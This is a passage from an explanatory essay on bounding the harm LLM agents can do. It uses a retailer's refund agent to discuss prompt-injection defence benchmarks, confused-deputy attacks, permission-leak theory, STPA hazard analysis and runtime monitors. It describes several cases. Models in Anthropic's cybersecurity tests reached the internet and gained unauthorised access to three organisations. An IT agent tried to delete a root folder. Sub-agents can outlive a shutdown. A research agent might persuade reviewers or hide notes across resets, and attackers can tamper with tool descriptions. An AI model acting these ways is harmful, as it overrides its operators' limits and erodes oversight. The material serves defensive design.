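| ASB | Successful attacks | 46.8% | 19.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
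| | Completed tasks | 77.8% | 44.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

CaMeL and Progent stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDyn, but the agents could do almost none of their work. An agent with no tools would have been just as secure. CaMeL's poor performance is expected, since it has to plan before it reads anything. On the more routine tasks in AgentDojo, Progent lowered the task completion rate by about five percentage points, while CaMeL halved it.

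Du and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, because they designed RATION and most of them work at Perplexity, an AI search company. Others report better results for CaMeL. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance there as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Differences in the models and in the policies researchers write could explain some of the gap. RATION also had an advantage, because its limits came from earlier runs of other tasks in the same benchmark. A retailer with a new kind of ticket would have no earlier runs from which to set limits.

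The percentages come from samples of attacks, so they are not upper limits, and they can rise when attackers know the defence. Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap's telecommunications tasks against two automated attackers that repeatedly revised their planted text. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one attacker and 15.7% with the other. Most of the successful attacks altered the agent's descriptions of what each tool does. The designers had assumed nobody could tamper with these descriptions. When the software restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2% for both attackers.

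## Where limits on permissions fail

The refund agent's $400,000 limit is based on the assumptions that the retailer has worked out the most damage the permitted actions can do and that the agent can't take any others. Either assumption can be false without anybody noticing. Making both true can also leave an agent too restricted to be worth running.

### Harm from permitted actions

The retailer limits the agent to the orders of whoever opened the ticket, but someone returning a gift has no order of their own, so the agent has to open the buyer's. Suppose the retailer allows this for anyone who quotes the code on the gift receipt. Someone who received a kettle as a present quotes the code and asks where the kettle came from. The agent is allowed to read the order and to reply to the contact address on the ticket. It does both and includes the buyer's home address in the reply, which breaks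 none of the retailer's rules.

An assessor who judges the tools one at a time will miss this. Reading an order does no harm if the agent tells nobody, and an email does none if it contains nothing private. The loss comes from using the two together:

ℓ(read, then email) > ℓ(read) + ℓ(email).

The limit L is the worst loss over whole sequences, so the assessor has to consider combinations of tools. The refund agent's four tools make six pairs. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

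Some developers block combinations of permissions they consider dangerous. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. One described an agent that would never use a confidential sales database together with Google Search unless the company had approved Google to receive the data.

A rule like that would stop the refund agent from working, because nearly every ticket involves both an order and an email. The retailer would do better to keep private details away from the model. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which the agent writes with placeholders, and trusted code checks that each value may go to the recipient before filling it in. The agent could write "We have refunded [amount] for your [item]", and the code would complete the sentence. If the agent wrote "[buyer's address]" in an email to a gift recipient, the code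 would not fill it in, because gift recipients have no right to see the address.

This means deciding who may see each field. It also fails for free text that the agent needs to read, such as a delivery note that mentions where the buyer's mother lives. The retailer then has to rely on the model's discretion, which is weak protection. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

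### Borrowed authority

Someone who lacks a permission can sometimes act through a program that has it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the system directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

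The compiler acted with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which set applied to which file. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs don't work. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in the system directory, because some users had good reasons to write there. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two sets. At one point the rule for opening a file contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

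Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable access tokens. The compiler holds a token for its statistics file, and the user supplies a token for the output file. A user who has no token for the billing file can't direct output to it, and the compiler never has to check file names.

Tokens can keep the refund agent out of a stranger's order, but they can't stop it from granting a false refund request. Customers can't issue refunds themselves, so the agent's job is to use a permission they lack on their behalf. A token doesn't show whether a request is honest, so the retailer still has to rely on the $200 limit.

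An agent can also act through another agent's permissions. Suppose the retailer adds a chat agent that answers questions on its website but can't pay refunds. A customer persuades it to send the refund agent the message "Support has approved a refund on order 4471." Reid and colleagues note that language models are particularly likely to accept such a message, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

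They recommend narrowing authority each time one agent hands work to another, and checking, before every sensitive action, that the responsible person has authorised it. The chat agent could then pass on a customer's request but not an approval, and the refund agent would treat the message like any other ticket. Checking only at the start of a task is not enough, because somebody may withdraw a permission while the task is running.

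### Authority that spreads

If programs can give one another permissions, the assessor has to know where each permission could end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that this can be impossible to determine.

They represented permissions as a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A command changes the table by checking that certain cells contain certain rights, then carrying out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or removes a right, a row or a column. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

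A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether the table is safe.

The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and one of its rights records the symbol on that square. An "own" right links each row to the next, which keeps the squares in order. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command makes one move, creating a new row when the machine needs more tape. One right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will reach that state,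 so none can determine whether that right will leak.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that some individual sets of commands are so complex that no algorithm can always answer the question. It becomes answerable when the commands are restricted more tightly.

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They can't create rows or columns | Yes, but it probably takes exponential time |
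| Each performs a single operation | Yes, but no known method is fast for all such systems |
| They follow the "take-grant" rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

If no rows or columns can be added, the number of possible tables is finite, so a computer could in principle check them all. But a table with ten rows, 100 columns and four kinds of right has 4,000 entries, each present or absent, so about 10¹²⁰⁴ tables are possible. Limiting each command to a single operation is too restrictive for most real systems, since creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

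In the take-grant model, a program with permission can take rights from another program or grant rights to it. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with the fast method for deciding safety, also in 1976. The model's weakness is that a program allowed to grant rights can pass on any right it holds, so a designer can't let it share only some of them.

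In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, though neither overturns the main theorem. One was in the proof for single-operation commands, which relied on the assumption that an analyst could ignore the removal of rights. That assumption fails because, under the 1976 definition, removing a right and then giving it back counts as a leak. If the retailer suspended the refund agent's access to orders every night and restored it every morning, the system would count as unsafe even though the routine is harmless. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and suggested asking instead whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start. They proved that no algorithm can answer that question for every system either.

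A designer only needs a system whose answer is easy to find, not an algorithm that works for every system. For example, if commands can only remove rights, no right can appear anywhere new. Progent's automatic policy changes follow the same principle. The retailer could leave out any command that lets one agent give a right to another.

Harrison and colleagues recommend leaving trusted people out of the analysis, because a manager who can grant a right would make almost any table unsafe. This assumes the manager refuses bad requests. If an agent's message can persuade a busy manager to click "approve", the right can still spread and the analysis won't show it, so approvals need separate attention.

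### General-purpose tools

A short list of tools can be misleading if one of them is general. A shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, lets an agent do anything its computer account is allowed to do. The list of permissions has one entry, "run a command", but a keyboard has about 95 characters, so there are roughly 10¹⁹⁸ possible 100-character commands.

If the retailer gives the refund agent a shell so that it can shrink customers' photographs of broken goods, the agent can also delete the photographs, read any other file its account can open, and perhaps find the password for the payment service. Lee and colleagues interviewed a developer who had a similar worry. The security team at the developer's company had flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on the machine.

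Checking the text of each command is unreliable. A deny-list can block the usual command for deleting a file, but a short program can delete the same file without using that command. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always recognises such programs. A checker that refuses whatever it can't prove harmless would block many of the commands that make a shell useful.

The most direct solution is to replace the general tool with a narrow one. A tool that only shrinks photographs has a small, known set of effects, and an assessor can read its code. One developer in the IBM study gave an agent tools so specific that there was little doubt about what each could do. But somebody has to build and maintain a tool for every job.

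If an agent needs a shell, the retailer can limit what the shell can reach instead of what the agent can type. It could run each command on a separate machine that has no network connection or passwords and contains only a copy of one photograph. The agent could still write any of the 10¹⁹⁸ commands, but the worst it could do is waste computing time, ruin the copy or return a misleading picture. The assessor can work that out without reading any of the commands, provided the separation works.

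A browser is harder to confine because most of its uses involve the outside world. The retailer could allow only the courier's website, so that the agent can check whether a parcel has arrived. But if the agent is logged in, the site might also let it redirect or cancel deliveries. Even without a login, the agent could send a customer's details to the courier by typing them into a search box. A list of permitted websites does little to limit what the agent can do on those sites. If the agent only needs a parcel's status, a tool that sends the courier a tracking number and returns the status would be safer than a browser.

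### Tools and agents that arrive during a run

An assessor calculates the worst permitted outcome for the actions available at the time. If the set of permitted sequences grows from S to S′, the worst outcome can stay the same or become worse, but it can't improve:

max ℓ(b) over S′ ≥ max ℓ(b) over S.

The purchasing agent that finds a comparison service in a public registry extends its own action space in this way. An agent may also be able to start other agents, called sub-agents, to share its work. Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent do this on complicated tickets, and the retailer's code counts refunds by agent instead of by ticket. Ten sub-agents could then pay $200 each on the same ticket, a total of $2,000, without any payment exceeding the limit.

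The retailer can prevent this by attaching the limit to the ticket. More generally, sub-agents can share their parent's allowance. If the parent may spend B and gives its k sub-agents allowances of B₁ to Bₖ, the code should require

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ ≤ B,

and subtract their allowances from what the parent can still spend itself. The total then stays the same however many sub-agents there are.

Sub-agents can also keep working unseen after somebody shuts down the supervising agent that started them. Reid and colleagues describe this case and recommend a shutdown signal that passes to every sub-agent, a time limit on each one, and a cap on how many can run at once. The time limit stops an abandoned sub-agent even if the signal fails.

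For tools, the simplest defence is a fixed list. The harness connects only to tools on the list, and a person must approve additions. The list has to cover what each tool can do as well as its name. If the payment company adds a store-credit option to its refund tool, code that checks only the cash amount would let the agent issue $1,000 in credit. The retailer's code should reject any option it doesn't recognise. A fixed list suits the refund agent, but it would prevent the purchasing agent from using suppliers and services it discovers while working.

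The retailer can't put its customers on a fixed list, and some of them may use their own agents. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may believe it controls every agent in its system when a customer or supplier has connected another. An email that used to reach a person, who might answer the next day, could now reach software that replies with a different story within seconds. The $200 limit still holds, but if the retailer was relying on customers being too slow or busy to open 50 tickets each, it now needs code that limits tickets per customer.

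### Limits that are not really in place

An assessor may be told that an agent "cannot share customer data" when the only safeguard is an instruction in its prompt. Developers in the IBM study typically relied on prompts to set out what their agents should and shouldn't do. One said that such constraints "are not really constraints", and eight of the 35 were concerned that their agents would violate them.

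In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which tests lacked the isolation that should have limited the models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had both assumed that it had no internet access, and the models' prompt stated this. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody discovered the mistake until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

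SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case that also involved Irregular, and that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single underlying problem in one test scenario. The commentary points out that even careful agreements about the scope of a test depend on the environment working as both parties believe. The targets were supposed to be fictional, so the worst permitted outcome must have looked harmless, but that conclusion depended on the assumption about the network being correct.

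A limit that nobody switched on is worse than one that occasionally fails, because it stays off. Suppose the code that limits refunds fails at random on one day in 10,000. The retailer would then be unprotected for an average of 0.0365 days a year. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance that nobody connected the code to the live payment service. In that case the retailer would be unprotected all year, and its records might show no sign of trouble. The average would be 3.65 days a year, a hundred times as many.

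This kind of fault is easy to test for. Someone at the retailer can submit a $201 refund through the agent's own connection and see whether the code refuses it. One attempt shows whether the limit works on that route because the code, unlike the model, handles the same request the same way every time. The retailer doesn't need the thousands of tickets that the rule of three would require.

Other routes may still be open, such as an old staff login or a second payment service. Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every internet access path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A list of paths might also be incomplete, but it is much shorter than a list of everything an agent might do, and the retailer can shorten it further by closing any path the agent doesn't need.

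### What tight limits cost

Narrow tools, fixed lists and checks at every step make an agent easier to assess, but they reduce what it can do. Fifteen of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed had constrained their agents' adaptability, for example by fixing the possible responses or the order of the steps. Eight had restricted their agents' tools and surroundings, seven had restricted the agents' autonomy, and five had given the agents easier goals.

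One of the 15 had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The agent was more adaptable, but its results were harder to repeat. The agent now runs as a "predefined workflow", which removes much of what made it an agent. Another developer said "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. Twelve of the 35 described a conflict between reducing risk and keeping performance high.

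All the developers worked at IBM and had experience managing these risks, so the study can't show how common such limits are elsewhere. Each developer also analysed only one risk in detail, and some of the other 20 may have constrained adaptability for reasons that didn't come up. The researchers recorded what developers said about the loss of usefulness but did not measure it. The AgentDyn results for CaMeL and Progent are more direct evidence of this loss, because agents with those defences could do almost none of their work.

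Reid and colleagues found a similar pattern when they consulted a selection of companies. Agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. It was not yet clear to them what flexible, highly autonomous agents could usefully do in such roles. Agents used inside companies had more freedom where people could review their output or software could test it, as with computer code.

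Narrow work can still be valuable, and an organisation can often calculate what a limit costs. Suppose 5% of the retailer's tickets, or 100 a day, concern refunds above the agent's $200 limit and go to staff. At five minutes each, they take a little over eight hours. Raising the limit to $500 would let the agent handle 80 of them, saving nearly seven hours of work, or about $200 a day at $30 an hour. It would also raise the most the agent could pay out in a day from $400,000 to $1 million. A large company might accept that, but a small one would probably rather pay somebody to handle the tickets.

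## Deriving constraints from unacceptable losses

Every limit on an agent has drawbacks, so an organisation has to decide which ones are worth having. Choosing limits by reviewing each tool separately can miss harmful combinations of tools, such as the one that revealed a buyer's address to a gift recipient. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT have developed since 2004, starts with unacceptable losses and works back to constraints that would prevent them.

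The method treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when no part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to turn off the descent engines at touchdown. The software relied on sensors on the legs to detect the landing, but these also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The software turned off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part was broken.

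### Losses and hazards

The analyst first identifies the groups the system affects and what each one values, then turns each value into a loss. The retailer has already named wrong payments and leaked customer details as losses. Customers also value getting what they are owed, so the analyst adds a third loss, valid claims going unpaid.

The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to these losses:

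- The retailer pays more on an order than it owes.
- A customer's details are available on somebody else's ticket.
- A valid claim stays unpaid after the deadline.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to spot in a longer list. Reversing each hazard gives a first constraint, such as "the retailer must not pay more on an order than it owes". Other constraints cover what should happen if prevention fails. For example, if the retailer overpays, it must find out and stop further payments. Code can't enforce these constraints yet, because it can't look up what the retailer "owes".

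### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The retailer's diagram has a manager at the top, who writes the agent's instructions and can switch the agent off. The next level down has the agent, which pays refunds and sends emails, and the harness, which gives the agent access to orders. The payment service is at the bottom. Order records and customers' messages go back to the agent, and a daily refund total goes to the manager.

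An arrow from the manager to the agent means that the manager can give an instruction, not that the agent will follow it. This convention suits language models, which do not always follow their instructions.

Drawing the diagram can reveal faults before any further analysis. The agent decides whether to pay for a broken kettle, but its only information about the kettle comes from the person asking for money. The manager could stop a fraud but sees only a total of about $8,000, in which an extra $400 would be hard to notice.

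### Four ways an action can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst asks when each action in the diagram would lead to a hazard. The table gives an example of each of the four types of unsafe action and, for each example, a constraint that code could enforce.

| Type | Unsafe action | Constraint in code |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't pay, although the warehouse received the returned goods five days ago | Pass the ticket to staff after five days |
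| Given when unsafe | The agent refunds an order that the retailer has already refunded in full | Refuse any refund that would bring the total for the order above its price |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays for a return before the goods reach the warehouse | Refuse refunds on returns until the warehouse has scanned the parcel |
| Wrong duration | The harness leaves the agent's access to an order open after the ticket closes | Cancel the access and clear the agent's context when the ticket closes |

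The last row concerns access because a refund happens at a single moment and can't last too long.

The description of each unsafe action gives the real situation, not what the agent has concluded about it. The second row states that the agent pays again after the retailer has refunded the order, but not why. The analyst looks for the reasons in the next step.

Researchers have built software to enforce such rules. *MENTOR* (2026) checks the details of each proposed tool call against constraints, as the second row requires. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that can block a call if a required login hasn't happened first.

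These four constraints don't change the most that the retailer could lose in a day. Code can wait for a returned parcel, but none will come if a customer claims that a kettle arrived in pieces and the retailer doesn't want it back. Two thousand such false claims, each on a different order, would satisfy every constraint in the table and still cost $400,000. STPA helps the retailer choose constraints, but somebody still has to calculate the worst loss those constraints permit.

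### Why unsafe actions happen

The fourth step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could occur or how a safe action could go wrong afterwards. In the case of the double refund in the second row, order records might update only overnight, so the agent would not see a refund paid that morning. A customer might persuade the agent that the first refund never arrived. Or the agent might correctly request one refund, but the payment service loses its connection and sends the money twice.

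These scenarios also test the constraint. If the code reads the same out-of-date records as the agent, it will allow the second refund, so it has to keep its own running total. The code can't prevent the payment service's mistake, because the agent made only one request. To prevent that mistake, the retailer could give each payment a unique number and have the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

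New analysts can get stuck at this step. Thomas (2025) sets out a formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* to guide them and help reviewers find gaps. The number of scenarios can also grow quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe actions, one of each of the four types per control action. With four kinds of scenario for each unsafe action, the analyst would have 320 scenarios to consider.

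### Rules for a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked correctly.

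The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice, which gives two losses and two rules. An email must not contain anything private from its recipient, and after every change the agent must email everybody attending. Doshi and colleagues propose software outside the model that could enforce such rules in four ways:

- block an action
- require an action
- allow an action without asking
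- ask the user to confirm an action

Requiring an action is the least common of these in permission systems, which mostly control what an agent may do. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything that way, but it can leave people waiting for a meeting that was moved or cancelled.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a simplified model of the agent's tools and messages, using a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still move a meeting and notify people under the rules. This result depends on every piece of data having a correct label, such as "private", and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. They chose a narrow agent because they consider it difficult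 to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, so independent tests are more informative.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart, which also develops STPA software. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group had to produce software safety requirements for a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different analysis method for each system.

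| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the longest lists but took the most time. Per minute of work, it produced only about 10% more items than FMEA, but about 45% more than fault trees.

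The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so the researchers must have counted duplicates separately, unless no two groups reported the same requirement. The column shows which method produced the most requirements, but not how many STPA missed. The types of requirement are more useful for measuring that. Groups using STPA missed about 30% of the types that the three methods found between them, which contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the others do.

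The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, and there were only three group reports on each method. Experienced engineers might get different results, particularly with a method they use every week. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA found hazards that the standard aviation process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. But that comparison was a case study rather than an experiment, and Leveson helped carry it out.

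The results also depend on how much of the system the analyst includes in the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version that covers the development of a machine-learning system and the detailed functions of its learned parts. Ordinary STPA was quicker and simpler but found only some of the hazards that the extended version found. The extended version's designers made the comparison themselves, but the result is plausible because an analyst who leaves the training process out of the diagram has no reason to ask how training could go wrong.

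### STPA in AI development

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined how an agent doing research inside an AI company might send the company's code to outsiders. An earlier safety argument for the same situation already existed. The new analysis added causes from several parts of the organisation:

- Security staff might lack the authority to stop the agent when research managers want to finish a project.
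- The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious.
- A bug might leave information in the agent's memory after a reset, with nothing to check that the reset worked.
- The agent might save notes in files it has permission to change, then read them after a reset.

The first cause would be easy to miss in a list of the agent's tools. The retailer could have the same problem if its manager notices odd refunds during a busy sale but keeps the agent running because 2,000 tickets are waiting.

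The earlier argument was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding additional causes doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods. Mylius acknowledges that other methods might have found the same causes. The analysis also took its hazards from an existing threat model and worked through only one of 18.

Engineers increasingly use language models to carry out STPA. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, two earlier evaluations found that about half or less of the models' output was correct. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Iowa State University, therefore applies STPA to the analysis tools. The system it analyses includes the language model, the code that checks the model's output, and the engineer who can override that code. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and a system description that somebody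 has altered to steer the analysis.

The team derived eight rules for operating such tools from these hazards, including logging every call to the model and not distributing reports that fail their checks. The team linked each rule to the code that enforces it. Another 21 rules govern the content of the analysis, for example by forbidding invented safety standards.

Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse itself. Two strong models together produced text matching all eight operating rules and 18 of the other 21, while a weaker pair matched three of the eight and 12 of the 21. This is weak evidence that the models could derive the rules on their own, because the test searched for keywords and the models already had the rules in their instructions. With no rules in its instructions, the weaker pair matched six of the eight. An earlier run had suggested that adding rules would increase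 the number of matches, but the researchers report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under more controlled conditions.

### What analysts still have to list

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete". The types cover every case because a controller either takes an action or doesn't, and an action it takes can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst's list of unsafe actions can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the situations in which each action would be unsafe.

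The Iowa State tool's code creates a space for every combination of controller, action and type, and the language model must fill each space or explain why it doesn't apply, so no combination is left out. Yet when five models analysed the same three systems (an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's automatic landing), the average number of unsafe actions they listed per system ranged from 45 to 183. A longer list may contain more trivial entries, but a completed form alone doesn't show whether the analysis is thorough.

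STPA reduces how much a missing cause matters. The retailer's original list left out duplicate refunds that the agent itself suggests to customers. A limit on total refunds per order prevents the overpayment no matter who suggested the refund, so the retailer mainly needs to find out how the limit itself could fail, for example because records are out of date.

A missing loss is more serious, because every later step depends on the list of losses. Suppose the agent refuses refunds more often when customers write in poor English. If nobody has named unfair treatment as a loss, the analysis will contain no hazard or constraint for it, however carefully the analyst completes the other steps. Asking customers as well as managers what they value makes such an omission less likely, but no procedure can rule it out.

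A missing action has a similar effect. If the payment company adds store credit to its refund tool and nobody updates the diagram, the analyst won't ask when issuing credit would be unsafe. For an agent that finds new tools or starts other agents while it runs, the diagram can be out of date within minutes. The purchasing agent's comparison service, for example, would have its own controller and feedback, which nobody has analysed.

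The analyst can include such changes by treating "connect to a new tool" as an action in the original diagram. That action is unsafe when nobody has assessed the tool, so the resulting constraint would again limit the agent to a fixed list of approved tools. A less restrictive constraint would let the agent connect to any service but prevent it from sending money or customer data to unapproved ones. The analyst wouldn't have to know what the new service does, as long as the code controls every route by which money or data could leave.

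## Limits on outcomes: monitors, fallback controllers and loss caps

An outcome constraint limits the state a system can reach, or its total effect, regardless of which actions lead there. The retailer could add one by having its code stop refunds once the day's total reaches $10,000. The agent's permissions allow $400,000 of refunds, each acceptable by itself, but their total would exceed the cap. The cap still allows the $8,000 of ordinary refunds.

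If x(t) is the state at time t and A is the set of allowed states, the constraint is

x(t) ∈ A at every time t.

For the retailer, x is the amount refunded so far today and A is the range from zero to $10,000. The cap covers wrong and deserved refunds together, so wrong refunds can't exceed $10,000 a day.

To enforce such a limit, the code has to measure the state correctly and act early enough to keep it within A.

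### Why a monitor has to act early

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

If the brakes slow the car at a rate a, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It can avoid a wall at distance d only if

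d ≥ v² / 2a.

At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, the car needs 75 metres to stop. A monitor that checks every half second must also allow for the 15 metres the car covers between checks, so it has to brake at 90 metres. Engineers call a state "recoverable" if a given fallback can always keep the system within the rules from that state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

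In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS can do this without predicting the pilot's actions, because it predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and takes over when that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain.

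### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software that nobody can verify. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the decision module checks whether the resulting state would be recoverable. If not, the simple controller takes over.

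Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if someone replaces the fast program with a worse one.

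A flight controller is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a command is correct. The decision module therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

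The bound holds only if the simple parts work. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the engineers planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system crash can stop the simple controller or the decision module, which voids the guarantee. Engineers also have to know which states are recoverable, and according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching rule can only be as good as this knowledge. If engineers underestimate the recoverable region, the simple controller takes over too often, and if they overestimate it, the switch may come too late.

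The retailer's fallback can be a few lines of code that stop refunds and put tickets in a queue for staff. The retailer must also decide when the agent may resume. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a person checking the problem. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a vehicle to spend a minimum time under the simple controller so that the vehicle stabilises before the complex controller resumes.

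### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the errors may be unacceptable, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield, a component that stops unsafe actions during and after training. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

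One example is a 100-litre water tank with an inlet valve. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. If the learner opens the valve at 93 litres and nobody draws water, the tank could reach 99 litres before the valve can close. At 94 litres, it could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full.

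An algorithm derives this rule by treating the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. It starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then removes each state from which the surroundings could force the system out of the set, whatever the system did, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. Every remaining state has at least one safe action. The tank's game has 602 states, so a computer can solve it completely. The result applies to any learner because the algorithm doesn't depend on how the learner works.

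It doesn't apply to every tank, however. If three litres a second can flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield relies on the assumption that its model covers everything the environment might do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that the environments of language-model agents violate this assumption. Nobody has a model of what customers will write to the refund agent, for example.

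Some rules need no such model. The refund total changes only when the retailer pays a refund, so code can enforce the cap without predicting customers. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers exactly if it keeps a running total and has a clock that the agent can't alter. Code can also enforce rules about the order of an agent's steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that its system obeyed such rules in 100% of its benchmark tests, because it lets the language model output only calls that satisfy them. That figure measures obedience to the written rules, which may have gaps.

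### A limit on average cost

Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers who try to make reinforcement learning safe generally either use a shield or change the learner's objective to reduce risk. The new objective might be to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost below a limit d:

E[cost] ≤ d.

This controls the average but not the worst case. If costs can't be negative, the most that follows about large losses is

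P(cost ≥ x) ≤ d / x.

The retailer's agent could satisfy a limit of $1,000 on the average daily loss and still have a 10% chance of losing $10,000 in a day.

A daily cap of $10,000 would rule out a larger loss on any one day but allow a loss of $10,000 every day, ten times the permitted average. A retailer that cares about both needs a cap for the worst day and evidence from testing or audits for the average.

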